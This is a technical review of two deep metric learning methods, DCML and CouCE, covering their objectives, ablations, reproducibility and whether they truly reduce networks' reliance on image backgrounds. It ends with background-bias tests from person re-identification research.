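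During training, each environment has its own attention net, with parameters $\theta_j$. A penalty keeps these parameters close to their average $\hat\theta$, because attention to the object should not depend on the mix of contexts. At test time, DCML uses a single attention net with the averaged parameters.

A further penalty pulls together the embeddings of images from the same class. This could reduce the influence of backgrounds that vary within a class, because it pushes a tiger in a forest and a tiger in a zoo toward similar embeddings. However, if 90% of the tigers are in forests and the rest are in zoos, only about 18% of random tiger pairs include both backgrounds. The penalty also discourages embedding differences due to pose and lighting, and it would do so even without environments.

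Writing $a_i^{(j)}$ for the attention that net $j$ gives to image $i$, the full objective is

$$L = \sum_{j=1}^{k}\Big[L_{env}(d_j) + \alpha\,\big\|\nabla_{c \mid c=1} L_{env}(d_j)\big\|^2 + \beta\,\|\theta_j - \hat\theta\|^2 + \gamma \sum_{y_i = y_l}\big\|a_i^{(j)} \odot h_i - a_l^{(j)} \odot h_l\big\|^2\Big] + L_{er}$$

Here $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the strength of the three penalties, and $L_{er}$ is the ordinary loss on the unweighted training set, which Deng and Zhang treat as one more environment.

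Training alternates between two steps. In the first, DCML holds the image weights fixed and trains the network, the attention nets and the proxies to make $L$ small. Every few epochs (passes through the training data), it holds the model fixed instead and adjusts the image weights. The aim is now the opposite, to find environments in which the current model violates invariance as much as possible:

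$$\max_{w} \sum_j \Big[\big\|\nabla_{c \mid c=1} L_{env}(d_j)\big\|^2 + \big\|\nabla_{\theta_j \mid \theta_j=1} L_{env}(d_j)\big\|^2\Big]$$

The second term does the same for the attention as the first does for the proxies. DCML then trains the model on the new environments. In the main experiment on birds, it uses two environments, updates them every five epochs and trains for 20 epochs in total.

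### What the search for weights is likely to find

Deng and Zhang do not analyse which images end up with high weights in which environment. The first term of the search suggests an answer for the simple case of two classes and two environments. Let $g_i$ be image $i$'s contribution to the gradient. It is positive if the model currently gets the image wrong and negative if it gets it right. With weights $w_i$ and $1 - w_i$, the search maximises

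$$\Big(\sum_i w_i\,g_i\Big)^2 + \Big(\sum_i (1 - w_i)\,g_i\Big)^2$$

This is largest when one environment gets all the images with positive $g_i$ and the other gets all those with negative $g_i$. If run to completion, the search would therefore separate the model's errors from its successes. But DCML takes a limited number of steps and also has the attention term, so it will separate them less completely.

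This works very well in the original two-cue example, where the background is right in 95% of images and the object cue in 90%. The model follows the background, so its errors are exactly the images with a misleading background. Splitting the images by these errors gives one environment where the background is always wrong and another where it is always right. The object cue is right 90% of the time in both, so the penalty strongly favours it.

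If the two percentages are swapped, the model relies on the object and makes its errors on images where the object cue is misleading. The background is then right 90% of the time in both environments, so the penalty favours the background. The search helps only if the model initially relies mainly on the background.

*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020) finds the same dependence in a closely related method for classifiers, which splits the data so that a fixed reference model violates invariance as much as possible. The paper proves that the violation is strongest when the reference model relies only on the spurious cue, but this guarantee does not cover a model that mixes spurious and valid cues. DCML's reference model is the current network, which very likely uses both and changes during training. If DCML did remove the network's reliance on the background halfway through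 training, the later environments would have to differ in something else.

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) show more generally, in *ZIN*, that invariant features cannot be learned from data that is not already divided into environments, unless there is extra information or a built-in assumption about which features are stable. The swapped example shows why, since the labels and cues alone do not reveal which cue is the background. Lin and colleagues propose supplying auxiliary information about the images, which DCML does not use, and give necessary and sufficient conditions for this to work.

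The experiments are more encouraging than the theory. On Waterbirds, *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* found useful splits even with a reference model that mixed both kinds of cue. *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) tested inferred environments on Colored-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour is the shortcut. The inferred environments could work better than those supplied with the dataset, and they made invariant learning possible when the data came from only one environment.

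DCML needs a built-in assumption, which could be that networks tend to learn simple scene cues first. This is plausible for some bird photos but less so for the car photos, where networks rely on the background only a little.

### Results on the standard tests

Deng and Zhang report these results, in percent, for the joined 512-dimensional embeddings of the protocol by Musgrave and colleagues:

| Dataset | Measure | CosFace | Best other loss | DCML |
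|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200-2011 | Recall@1 | 67.32 | 68.43 | 70.09 |
| CUB-200-2011 | MAP@R | 26.70 | 26.85 | 28.36 |
| Cars-196 | Recall@1 | 85.52 | 86.38 | 87.43 |
| Cars-196 | MAP@R | 27.57 | 28.07 | 30.29 |
| SOP | Recall@1 | 75.79 | 76.20 | 77.88 |
| SOP | MAP@R | 46.92 | 47.88 | 50.00 |

DCML improves on its base loss by 1.9 to 2.8 points in Recall@1 and 1.7 to 3.1 points in MAP@R. The published margins of error are about 0.1 to 0.3 points, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance. Performance also improves without joining the four embeddings. With single 128-dimensional embeddings, Recall@1 rises from 59.63% to 62.28% on the birds and from 74.67% to 78.58% on the cars. This is a respectable result, since most new losses in the field turned out to be no better than old ones.

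The CosFace figures are identical to those of Musgrave and colleagues, so Deng and Zhang evidently copied them rather than retraining the baseline. Differences in code could therefore explain part of the gap. This effect is probably small, because their version of DCML without environments reaches 67.69% on the birds, close to the copied 67.32%.

None of the experiments changes the backgrounds, so the gains may not come from better use of the object. Deng and Zhang also show the top results for three car queries and three bird queries. They note that DCML retrieves some images of the right class that look quite different from the query, but they show no CosFace results for comparison.

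The SOP result is hard to reconcile with the claim that DCML removes the influence of the background. BGAugment lowered MAP@R on the original SOP images with every loss, partly by removing a useful cue, whereas DCML makes its largest MAP@R gain on this dataset. A method that had stopped using SOP backgrounds would more likely have lost accuracy than gained three points, although DCML could have lost some background information and gained more elsewhere.

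### What the ablations show

An ablation removes or changes one part of a method to see how much that part contributes. Deng and Zhang ran their ablation on the bird images, using 512-dimensional embeddings.

| Version | Recall@1 | MAP@R |
|---|---|---|
| Full DCML | 70.09 | 28.36 |
| No invariance penalty ($\alpha = 0$) | 68.87 | 27.13 |
| No penalty on attention differences ($\beta = 0$) | 68.96 | 27.78 |
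| No same-class penalty ($\gamma = 0$) | 68.86 | 28.03 |
| No attention net | 69.03 | 27.88 |
| Random weights | 69.12 | 27.72 |
| No environments | 67.69 | 26.56 |

The environments account for nearly all of the improvement, because the version without them is barely better than CosFace in Recall@1 and slightly worse in MAP@R. However, random weights raise Recall@1 from 67.69% to 69.12%, which is 60% of the gain from learned weights, and they achieve 64% of the gain in MAP@R.

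Random weights hardly change the mix of backgrounds. Suppose a class has 59 bird photos, 90% of them over water, and each photo gets a random weight between 0 and 1, drawn uniformly, in each of two environments. The weighted share of water photos in an environment would typically differ from 90% by about two percentage points. For the whole training set, the difference would be a fraction of a point. A penalty that compares two environments this similar does almost nothing to reduce the network's reliance on the background.

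The gain from random weights looks more like regularisation, which means constraining a network so that it doesn't fit its training data too closely. Several parts of DCML could have this effect with any random split. The invariance penalty discourages over- and underconfidence, and averaging several attention nets makes the final one less dependent on particular images. The same-class penalty may also contribute, since the paper doesn't say whether the version without environments keeps it.

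The remaining lead of 0.97 points in Recall@1 is the paper's best evidence for the learned environments. But two further experiments show that this lead depends on the settings.

| Setting varied | Recall@1 |
|---|---|
| Environments updated every 1 / 3 / 5 / 10 epochs | 69.63 / 69.38 / 70.09 / 69.95 |
| Number of environments: 2 / 5 / 10 / 15 | 70.09 / 69.89 / 69.47 / 69.10 |

With an update every three epochs, the learned weights beat the random ones by only 0.26 points. With 15 environments, they do no better than the random ones. The scores fall, rise and fall again across the update intervals, which suggests that differences of half a point may be noise. The main results use the two settings with the highest test scores, and Deng and Zhang do not say how they chose these settings. They describe tuning only $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$.

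The decline from two environments to 15 is surprising if DCML works by removing background features, because more environments should expose more of these features. Deng and Zhang suggest that a model is harder to train on many environments at once. Another possible cause is that each image's weights sum to one, so with 15 environments its average weight in each is 1/15. This changes the balance between the loss and the penalties unless the coefficients are tuned again.

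Even a clear advantage for learned weights would not prove that they work by reducing the model's reliance on the background, because a search that sorts images by the model's errors also emphasizes difficult examples, which has long helped metric learning. Deng and Zhang could have tested the causal explanation by using masks to check whether the learned environments contain different backgrounds, or by swapping the backgrounds of the test images for both versions, but they did neither.

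In their conference slides, Deng and Zhang describe DCML as a combination of backdoor adjustment and IRM, but the adjustment is hard to find in the final objective. Backdoor adjustment would average over a more balanced mix of contexts, while the environments in DCML add up to the original mix. Nearly everything specific to DCML is in its penalties, so it is better understood as an attempt at invariance, and it has the weaknesses of IRM.

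### Published limits of invariant risk minimisation

According to *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), the original guarantee for IRM requires sufficiently diverse training environments and covers only linear representations with linear classifiers, so it does not apply to deep networks.

Rosenfeld and colleagues studied a model in which some features of each example have the same relation to the label in every environment, while others have a relation that varies. In the linear case, IRM finds the ideal predictor if there are more environments than dimensions of varying features. Otherwise, it relies on the varying features. A predictor that uses only those features can even have a lower training loss than the ideal one. If backgrounds took up ten dimensions, IRM would need at least eleven environments, but DCML compares two at a time.

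Deng and Zhang update the environments partly so that training covers more of them. On the bird images, an update every five epochs over 20 epochs would give about ten environments in total. This partly answers the objection, but each training step still compares only the two current environments, and later training could undo what the network learned from earlier ones.

The nonlinear case is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a predictor can nearly minimise the penalised objective and behave almost exactly like the ideal predictor on the training data, yet make nearly the same predictions as an ordinarily trained model in environments that are different enough. If the link between the varying features and the label is reversed in those environments, its accuracy is close to zero. They extend these results to several proposed alternatives to IRM.

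*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) shows that the practical version of IRM, which uses the dummy classifier, can miss the intended invariance even in very simple problems modelled on IRM's own motivating examples. When it does, it can generalise worse than ordinary training. The paper also shows that when several predictors are invariant, the one with the lowest loss in the training environments may do badly in new ones.

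These results show what can go wrong, but they don't show that a network trained with the penalty will end up at one of the bad solutions. Rosenfeld and colleagues also assume that the environments are known and the data unlimited, and they do not consider an attention net or a same-class penalty. DCML might still reduce reliance on the background, but the theory gives no reason to assume that it does, so the claim needs direct evidence.

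### The reassessment in the CouCE paper

Yuan and colleagues, who present CouCE as an improvement on DCML, adapted the official DCML code to ResNet-50. They report that Recall@1 was lower on all three datasets than in the original paper, by roughly 2% on average. They give no table of these results. Their main comparison includes DCML only with BN-Inception, and its figures there are also lower than the original ones:

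| Dataset | Original paper: Recall@1 / MAP@R | CouCE paper: Recall@1 / MAP@R |
|---|---|---|
| CUB-200-2011 | 70.09 / 28.36 | 67.73 / 25.28 |
| Cars-196 | 87.43 / 30.29 | 86.36 / 27.41 |
| SOP | 77.88 / 50.00 | 77.84 / 48.06 |

On the birds, 67.73% is about what Deng and Zhang got without any environments. The protocols differ, so this may not be a failed replication. Deng and Zhang's figures come from four joined networks, each trained on three quarters of the training classes. Yuan and colleagues describe a 512-dimensional embedding trained on all 100 training classes, with a different optimiser and 80 epochs. They do not say whether they trained DCML this way themselves or, if not, how they obtained the BN-Inception figures.

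They find the drop on ResNet-50 surprising because they expect that network to be stronger. But Musgrave and colleagues found that, before metric learning, BN-Inception outperformed ResNet-50 on the birds and on the cars, where its Recall@1 was 46.9% against 43.5%. Still, every method listed with both networks in the CouCE comparison scores higher with ResNet-50, so a drop for DCML alone would suggest that the method is fragile. If the port used a single network, though, some of the drop may come from comparing it with four joined networks.

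Yuan and colleagues blame the drop on the reweighting, which they call "inverse co-occurrence frequency re-weighting". That would mean giving more weight to rare pairings of class and background, such as gulls on land. DCML has no record of the backgrounds, so it can't count these pairings. It instead chooses weights by how badly the current model violates invariance. The mistake may be only in the description, since Yuan and colleagues say they started from the official code. But it weakens their explanation of the drop, which they don't test separately.

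They also object that DCML never directly addresses the influence of background features on the embedding, but the attention net is designed to do this by subtracting the spurious part of the features. It is still unknown whether the net subtracts the right part. This cannot be determined from the lower scores, because Yuan and colleagues did not change the backgrounds either.

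## CouCE, which keeps a dictionary of background features

In a preprint from June 2026, Yuan and colleagues propose CouCE, which also works without masks or background labels. DCML reweights the training photos to expose the background, whereas CouCE searches the network's own embeddings for background features, stores them, and trains new embeddings to share as little as possible with them. A separate part perturbs the network's features to make the network less sensitive to pose and lighting. CouCE adds both parts to an ordinary proxy loss and discards them after training.

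### The gate, the queue and the penalty

An embedding in CouCE has 512 numbers, or channels. For each channel $c$, CouCE measures how much the values vary among images of the same class, and how much the averages of different classes vary. It combines the two variances into a gate:

$$w_c = \sigma\left(\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{intra}(c)}{\mathrm{Var}_{inter}(c)} - 1\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the 1 inside the brackets is an adjustable threshold. Yuan and colleagues reason that a channel probably describes the background if it varies a lot within classes but does not separate them. Such a channel gets a weight close to 1, while one that separates the classes should get a weight close to 0. Channels that hardly vary get exactly 0. Variances from a single batch are noisy, so CouCE uses a running average of the ratio that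 moves only 0.1% of the way toward each new value.

CouCE then multiplies every embedding in the batch by the gates, channel by channel, and scales the result to length one. It adds these vectors to the dictionary, a queue of 2,048 entries in which new vectors replace the oldest. With batches of 120 images, the queue covers the last 17 batches, or about a third of the bird training set.

Next, CouCE estimates the background of each image. For an embedding $m_i$ and stored vectors $D_k$, it computes

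$$z_i = \sum_k A_{ik}\,D_k, \qquad A_{ik} = \frac{e^{m_i \cdot D_k/\sqrt{512}}}{\sum_l e^{m_i \cdot D_l/\sqrt{512}}}$$

The attention weights $A_{ik}$ sum to 1 and are larger for stored vectors that resemble the embedding. The weighted average $z_i$ is the "spurious feature", which is meant to contain the part of the embedding that comes from the background.

Finally, a penalty pushes the embedding away from this vector:

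$$L_{orth} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \cos^2(m_i, z_i)$$

where $N$ is the number of images in the batch. The penalty is zero when each embedding is at a right angle to its spurious vector. Suppose an embedding has a coordinate of 0.8 for the object and 0.6 for the background, and the spurious vector contains only background. The cosine is then 0.6 and the penalty 0.36. If training moves the embedding to 0.95 and 0.31, the penalty falls to 0.10. CouCE treats $z_i$ as fixed in this step, so the network can only lower the penalty by changing the embedding.

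CouCE could subtract the spurious part instead of using a penalty. Yuan and colleagues rejected this because, with an imperfect gate, subtraction would also remove useful features. On the bird dataset, subtraction gave a Recall@1 of 71.48%, compared with 72.32% with the penalty.

### Random changes to simulate pose and lighting

The other part of CouCE deals with the foreground nuisance from the causal graph, such as pose, viewpoint and lighting. It uses the Fourier transform, which describes a pattern as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). In images, amplitudes mostly reflect style and lighting, while phases mostly reflect shapes and where they are.

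CouCE changes the amplitudes partway through the network, in a feature map of 14 by 14 positions, whereas earlier work changed the amplitudes of the photo itself. It divides the waves into three bands, from coarse to fine, and multiplies the amplitudes in each band by a random factor. The factor lies between 0.8 and 1.2 for the coarsest waves, between 0.6 and 1.4 for the middle band, and between 0.2 and 1.8 for the finest. CouCE leaves the phases unchanged. The rest of the network then turns the altered map into a second embedding of the same image.

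CouCE compares each of the two embeddings with all the proxies and converts each embedding's similarities into a probability distribution over the classes. A penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ, pushes the two together. The embeddings may therefore move, as long as their similarities to the classes stay about the same. On the birds, this gave a Recall@1 of 71.96%, compared with 71.22% for a penalty on the distance between the two embeddings.

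Another term penalises covariance between channels, so that different channels carry different information. The full loss is

$$L = L_{proxy} + 0.05\,L_{orth} + 0.1\,L_{inv} + 0.04\,L_{cov}$$

where $L_{inv}$ is the KL penalty and $L_{cov}$ the covariance penalty.

The perturbation probably simulates changes in lighting and texture, but not in pose or viewpoint. Turning a car around changes where its parts appear in the image, and CouCE leaves the phases unchanged because they hold this layout. The perturbation also applies to the whole feature map, so it alters the pond's texture as well as the gull's. Any gain from it could therefore come partly from weaker reliance on the background.

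Yuan and colleagues argue that the perturbation must preserve what identifies the class, because a model trained on corrupted features could not improve at retrieval. Their own results contradict this. By their account, applying the strongest perturbation to all three bands destroys information that should be preserved, yet Recall@1 on the birds is still 71.45%, slightly above the 71.14% without perturbation. The noise may simply act as a regulariser.

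### Gains over the same loss without CouCE

The main experiments use Proxy-AN, a proxy loss from 2026, with a ResNet-50. The table shows what each part adds, in percent.

| Version | CUB-200-2011: Recall@1 / MAP@R | Cars-196: Recall@1 / MAP@R |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy-AN alone | 71.14 / 28.41 | 90.06 / 30.16 |
| With the dictionary | 72.32 / 29.37 | 91.47 / 31.26 |
| With the perturbation | 71.96 / 29.17 | 91.65 / 32.91 |
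| With both, no covariance term | 73.11 / 29.75 | 92.11 / 33.94 |
| Full CouCE | 73.23 / 30.03 | 92.73 / 34.36 |

The full method raises Recall@1 by 2.09 points on the birds and 2.67 on the cars, and MAP@R by 1.62 points on the birds and 4.20 on the cars. The dictionary alone accounts for 1.18 points of the Recall@1 gain on the birds and 1.41 on the cars. Most of the MAP@R gain on the cars comes from the perturbation.

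CouCE also improves other losses, raising the Recall@1 of Proxy-NCA and SoftTriple by 1.9 to 2.5 points on the two datasets. Even with CouCE, both losses remain below plain Proxy-AN, so the choice of base loss matters at least as much as adding CouCE.

These figures are averages over three training runs, and Yuan and colleagues do not report the spread. Comparable experiments by other groups vary by about 0.3 points between runs. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain a two-point gain, but it could explain the 0.12 points that the covariance term adds on the birds.

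Choosing settings by their test scores, a practice Musgrave and colleagues had already criticised, may have inflated the gains. Yuan and colleagues do not mention a validation set, and the default has the highest score on the test classes in every published comparison of settings. The effect on the full method seems limited, since other weights for the three penalties still give a Recall@1 of 72.58% to 73.05% on the birds. The perturbation is more sensitive to its temperature, which controls how sharply the distributions favour the nearest proxies. At the lowest and highest temperatures tested, Recall@1 on the birds falls below the baseline.

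Training with CouCE takes 15.4% longer per epoch and needs 17.2% more memory. Nearly all of the extra time comes from running the later layers twice for the perturbation, while the dictionary adds only 1.4%. Retrieval is as fast as before.

On SOP, CouCE reaches a Recall@1 of 82.34%, compared with 81.15% for the best earlier method in the comparison. However, Yuan and colleagues do not report Proxy-AN alone on this dataset, so there's no way to tell how much of the lead comes from CouCE. The base loss can make a large difference, since Proxy-AN alone beats every earlier method in their comparison on the bird dataset.

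### Recent methods without a causal model

PFML (Bhatnagar and Ahuja, 2024, *Potential Field Based Deep Metric Learning*) is the best earlier method in most of the comparison. It is modelled on electric charges. Embeddings and proxies of the same class attract each other, and those of different classes repel at short range. The attraction weakens with distance, unlike in most losses. DADA (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *Towards Improved Proxy-Based Deep Metric Learning via Data-Augmented Domain Adaptation*) is another strong competitor. It trains small classifiers to tell proxies from image embeddings and trains the network to make them fail, so that the proxies end up distributed like the images they represent. Neither method has a causal graph or treats the background specially.

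Both papers report higher scores for their methods than Yuan and colleagues list for them. Ren and colleagues also quote higher published scores for HIST, a method from 2022. The table gives Recall@1 with ResNet-50, in percent, for birds, cars and SOP.

| Method | As listed in the CouCE paper | As published earlier |
|---|---|---|
| HIST | 69.09 / 88.28 / 79.89 | 71.4 / 89.6 / 81.4 |
| DADA | 70.69 / 91.21 / 80.36 | 72.9 / 92.1 / 81.0 |
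| PFML | 71.01 / 91.40 / 81.15 | 73.4 / 92.7 / 82.9 |
| CouCE | 73.23 / 92.73 / 82.34 | none |

CouCE is 0.2 points behind PFML's published scores on the birds, level on the cars and 0.6 points behind on SOP. It is also level or slightly behind with BN-Inception, scoring 70.95%, 89.50% and 80.61% against PFML's published 71.5%, 90.1% and 80.6%. DADA's published MAP@R on the birds is 29.9%, almost the same as CouCE's 30.03%, although the CouCE comparison lists DADA at 27.31%.

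Yuan and colleagues probably retrained the earlier methods, since they list MAP@R values for PFML with ResNet-50 that are not in the PFML paper. Retraining every method in the same way can make a comparison fairer, but Bhatnagar and Ahuja trained PFML for 200 epochs with up to 15 proxies per class, whereas the CouCE experiments run for 80 epochs. If PFML was also trained for only 80 epochs, it may not have reached its best performance. The evidence that CouCE improves on Proxy-AN is clearer than the evidence that it sets a new record.

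DCML has no clear lead over these methods either. Bhatnagar and Ahuja also tested PFML under the protocol of Musgrave and colleagues, which Deng and Zhang used for DCML. On the birds, PFML had a Recall@1 of 70.1% and a MAP@R of 29.4%, compared with 70.09% and 28.36% for DCML. On the cars, PFML had 88.4% and 31.0%, compared with 87.43% and 30.29%.

PFML scores at least as well as DCML, even though it may tolerate background features. In PFML, the embeddings of gulls over water exert little pull on the distant embedding of a gull on land, which can settle near a different proxy of the same class. DCML's same-class penalty has roughly the opposite effect.

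The choice of network can also affect results far more than the choice of loss. When Bhatnagar and Ahuja replaced ResNet-50 with a small vision transformer, a newer type of network, PFML's Recall@1 rose from 73.4% to 87.8% on the birds and from 82.9% to 88.2% on SOP, but fell from 92.7% to 91.5% on the cars. Yuan and colleagues tested CouCE only with BN-Inception and ResNet-50, which date from 2015 and 2016, so it's unknown whether a two-point gain would remain on a stronger network.

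### Which features pass the gate

What the dictionary contains depends on the gate. The following analysis is an inference from CouCE's equations, not a finding by Yuan and colleagues.

The gate favours channels that do not separate the classes, but a shortcut is useful to the network because it separates them. In the earlier two-cue example, the background cue is right in 95% of images. Coded as +1 and −1, it averages 0.9 in one class and −0.9 in the other, so the variance is 0.81 between classes and 0.19 within them. The ratio of within-class to between-class variance is 0.23, which gives a gate of 0.32. The object cue, which is right in 90% of images, gets a gate of 0.39. The dictionary would therefore give slightly more weight to the object than to the background.

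The next table shows how the gate responds to cues of different reliability.

| Share of images in which the cue is right | Variance within / between classes | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.27 |
| 95% | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| 75% | 3.00 | 0.88 |
| 60% | 24.00 | 1.00 |

Real backgrounds may be less reliable cues than this example assumes, which would favour CouCE. A bird species can appear in several kinds of scene, and many species share a habitat. A channel for water could then resemble the cue that is right in 75% of images, which the gate lets through almost completely. Several weak background cues together could still mislead the network, and CouCE might catch these.

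But the gate cannot distinguish such a channel from one for pose, lighting or the difference between young and adult plumage, because all of these vary within classes and separate them only weakly. It measures how poorly a feature identifies the class, whatever part of the picture the feature comes from. Backgrounds that predict the class more strongly therefore contribute less to the dictionary.

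The gate also suppresses class-separating channels less than Yuan and colleagues say. They describe the weights of these channels as approximately 0, but a ratio of variances cannot be negative, so with a threshold of 1, the gate of an active channel never falls below $\sigma(-1)$, or about 0.27. Since CouCE scales the gated vector back to length one, only the relative sizes of the gates matter, and no active channel can be weighted more than 3.7 times as much as another.

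This limits how far gating can change an embedding. If all channels are active, the cosine between an embedding and its gated copy is at least

$$\frac{2\sqrt{0.27 \times 1}}{0.27 + 1} \approx 0.82$$

by a standard result known as the Kantorovich inequality. The two vectors are never more than about 35 degrees apart. The dictionary thus contains moderately altered copies of complete embeddings, with the features of the object still in them.

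The gate also needs several images of a class in each batch to measure variation within that class. On SOP, a random batch of 120 images would contain, on average, less than one pair of images of the same product. Getting a usable ratio there would require deliberately chosen batches, and Yuan and colleagues do not describe how they choose theirs. If the measured variance within classes were zero, every active channel would get 0.27, which after rescaling is the same as having no gate.

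### Whether the penalty performs the adjustment

The adjustment formula weights each background by its overall frequency, $P(b)$. Yuan and colleagues say that the attention weights approximate $P(b \mid m_i)$, the probability of a background given the embedding. Weighting by this probability brings back the dependence on the image that the formula is supposed to remove. For a photo of a tiger in a forest, an accurate estimate of $P(b \mid m_i)$ would put nearly all the weight on forests. In the earlier example, the result would be close to 0.9 instead of the adjusted value for tigers, 0.65.

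The effect of the attention depends on the length of the embeddings, which Yuan and colleagues do not state for this step. If the embeddings have length one, every dot product with a stored vector lies between −1 and 1. Dividing by $\sqrt{512}$, about 22.6, shrinks the differences so much that the largest weight is at most 1.09 times the smallest. The spurious vector is then close to the average of the queue for every image. Equal weights would be a reasonable estimate of $P(b)$ if the queue held only backgrounds, but the vector could not represent the background of a particular photo.

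Much longer embeddings would make the attention selective but would cause another problem. CouCE adds the current batch to the queue before computing the attention, so the queue includes a gated copy of the image's own embedding. That copy and those of other images in the same class are likely to be among the most similar entries. The penalty would then push the embedding away from a vector that describes the object as well as the scene.

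If the spurious vector is impure, the background can also remain when the penalty is zero. Suppose the vector has an object coordinate of 0.6 and a background coordinate of 0.8. An embedding with coordinates 0.8 and −0.6 is at a right angle to it, so the penalty is zero, but the embedding still depends strongly on the background, with the opposite sign.

Yuan and colleagues claim that as the penalty approaches zero, the embedding becomes orthogonal to the space spanned by the dictionary. This does not follow, because the penalty compares the embedding with only a single weighted average. Also, 2,048 varied vectors would normally span all 512 dimensions, in which case only the zero vector is orthogonal to all of them.

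Yuan and colleagues derive an approximation of the adjusted probability that averages the proxy similarities over the stored backgrounds, but their proxy loss uses the ordinary embedding without this average. The dictionary affects training only through the orthogonality penalty.

The dictionary may also help for reasons other than separating background from object. Without the gate, the queue holds plain recent embeddings and the method makes no attempt at that separation, yet Recall@1 on the birds still rises from 71.14% to 71.75%. This gain of 0.61 points is about half of the 1.18 points gained with the gate.

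If the attention is nearly uniform, the penalty discourages embeddings from pointing in the average direction of recent embeddings. Features that differ between classes, including scenes that separate them, largely cancel out in that average, leaving what most images have in common. Removing this shared part spreads the embeddings over more directions, which could improve retrieval regardless of background. *Deep Metric Learning with Soft Orthogonal Proxies* (2023) pursues a related idea. It adds a soft orthogonality term to Proxy-Anchor, describes this simply as regularisation, and reports better results than earlier methods on four benchmarks.

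The effect of the dictionary's size also fits this explanation. Performance improves up to 2,048 entries, then stays flat up to 8,192. Yuan and colleagues conclude that 2,048 entries cover the variety of backgrounds, but the average of 2,048 embeddings is also precise enough that adding more would hardly change it. Replacing the attention with a plain average of the queue would help separate the two explanations.

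### The evidence that CouCE removes background

The most direct evidence in the preprint is a set of heatmaps showing which parts of an image contribute most to a chosen vector. The heatmaps for the embedding highlight the birds and cars, while those for the spurious vector highlight water, tree trunks and roads. This counts against the suspicion that the dictionary mostly contains object features, since the two kinds of heatmap should then look more alike.

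However, Yuan and colleagues show these maps for only a few images they selected and give no score for the whole test set. Kobs and Hotho had already published a way to compute such a score from attribution maps and object masks. Applying their method to the spurious vector on every test image would show whether the pictured examples are typical.

The retrieval examples have the same limitation. In one, an ordinary network given a sandpiper query returns a dunlin, a plover and a stint before the right species, and Yuan and colleagues attribute the errors to the shared wetland background. But dunlins and stints are also small birds in the sandpiper family, so a network could confuse them against any background.

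Yuan and colleagues expect the dictionary to matter most for birds, where habitat correlates with species, and the perturbation to matter most for cars, which vary more in viewpoint and lighting. The ablations support this only in part. Within each dataset the results fit, since the dictionary raises Recall@1 more than the perturbation does on the birds (1.18 against 0.82 points) and less on the cars (1.41 against 1.59). But the dictionary helps more on the cars than on the birds, contrary to what they expected.

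The differences between datasets are harder to explain by background alone. The dictionary improves both MAP@R and Recall@1 more on the cars than on the birds, although Kobs and Hotho found that networks rely much less on the background in the car photos. Yuan and colleagues respond that the relative gain is larger on the birds, but for Recall@1 it is only slightly larger, at 1.7% over the baseline score against 1.6% on the cars. The dictionary also eliminates 14% of the baseline's wrong first results on the cars, compared with 4% on the birds. This pattern makes more sense if the dictionary also collects pose and lighting, as the analysis of the gate suggests, or if it acts as a general regulariser.

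As noted earlier, the claim that SOP backgrounds are clean conflicts with the swap test. CouCE's high score on SOP, like DCML's, doesn't show whether the network still uses those backgrounds.

A background-swap test would help to answer this, but Yuan and colleagues do not report one for any dataset. The test would be especially informative on the version with only the dictionary, because the perturbation also changes background textures. The experiments also leave out BGAugment. Training Proxy-AN with it would have shown whether the dictionary does better than pasting in random backgrounds.

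Yuan and colleagues promise to release their code once the paper is accepted. Without it, anyone who wants to run these tests has to rebuild the method and guess details the preprint omits, such as the embedding length in the attention step and the composition of the batches.

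## Tests of background reliance in animal and person re-identification

Re-identification means finding other images of the same individual, such as a person who walked past several security cameras or a jaguar that several tourists photographed. It is deep metric learning with each individual treated as a class. Systems compare embeddings because they must also handle people and animals that weren't in the training data. Security cameras and camera traps usually stay in one place, and many animals keep to a territory, so the same individual often appears in front of the same few backgrounds. Researchers in this field have removed or replaced the background and scored retrieval again, a kind of test that is missing for DCML and CouCE.

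### People and cameras

Tian, Yi and colleagues (2018), in *Eliminating Background-bias for Robust Person Re-identification*, tested reliance on backgrounds four years before Kobs and Hotho swapped the backgrounds of birds, cars and products. They merged two datasets, CUHK03 and Market-1501, and used a network that recognises body regions to separate each person from the background. They then made three edited versions of every photo. One replaces the background with a uniform average colour, one replaces it with a random picture from the internet, and one keeps the background but fills in the person with the average colour.

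For a network trained on the original photos, top-1 accuracy (the same as Recall@1) on CUHK03 fell by 10.3% with uniform backgrounds and by 28.4% with random ones, though both versions show the same people. Random backgrounds may have lowered accuracy more because they add a misleading cue as well as removing the original one.

When only the background was left, the same network had a top-1 accuracy of 5.3%, well above chance. A network trained only on backgrounds reached 37.1% on the background-only version of CUHK03 and 25.9% on the original photos. Some of this accuracy may come from the person's outline, which remains visible when the person is filled in with one colour.

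Training on random backgrounds made accuracy consistent across the original, uniform and random versions, but lowered accuracy on the original photos by 2% to 3%. Tian and colleagues' final system replaces the background half of the time, using backgrounds from real surveillance scenes. Luo and colleagues later used a similar half-and-half mixture for cropped objects.

This drop is much smaller than BGAugment's on SOP, and the scoring rules may explain part of the difference. *Person Re-identification with Bias-controlled Adversarial Training* (2019) points out that person benchmarks leave out correct matches that share the query's bias, such as its camera view. Finding the same person in front of the same wall therefore doesn't raise a network's score. But photos of other people from the query's camera stay in the database, and a network that matches backgrounds ranks them too high.

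Song, Park and Lee (2025) show in *Exploring the Camera Bias of Person Re-identification* that the problem gets worse when a model moves to new cameras. They clustered the embeddings of several models and measured how well the clusters matched the camera labels, using normalised mutual information, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 100 (perfect agreement). On CUHK03, which none of the models had trained on, grouping by true identity scores 0.1 because people are spread evenly over the cameras. An older model trained without identity labels scored 17.6, and two strong supervised models scored 3.9 and 1.6. Camera bias is therefore common on unfamiliar data, but much weaker in the best models.

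Song and colleagues reduce the bias without retraining. For an embedding $f$ from camera $c$, they compute

$$\hat f = \frac{f - m_c}{\sigma_c}$$

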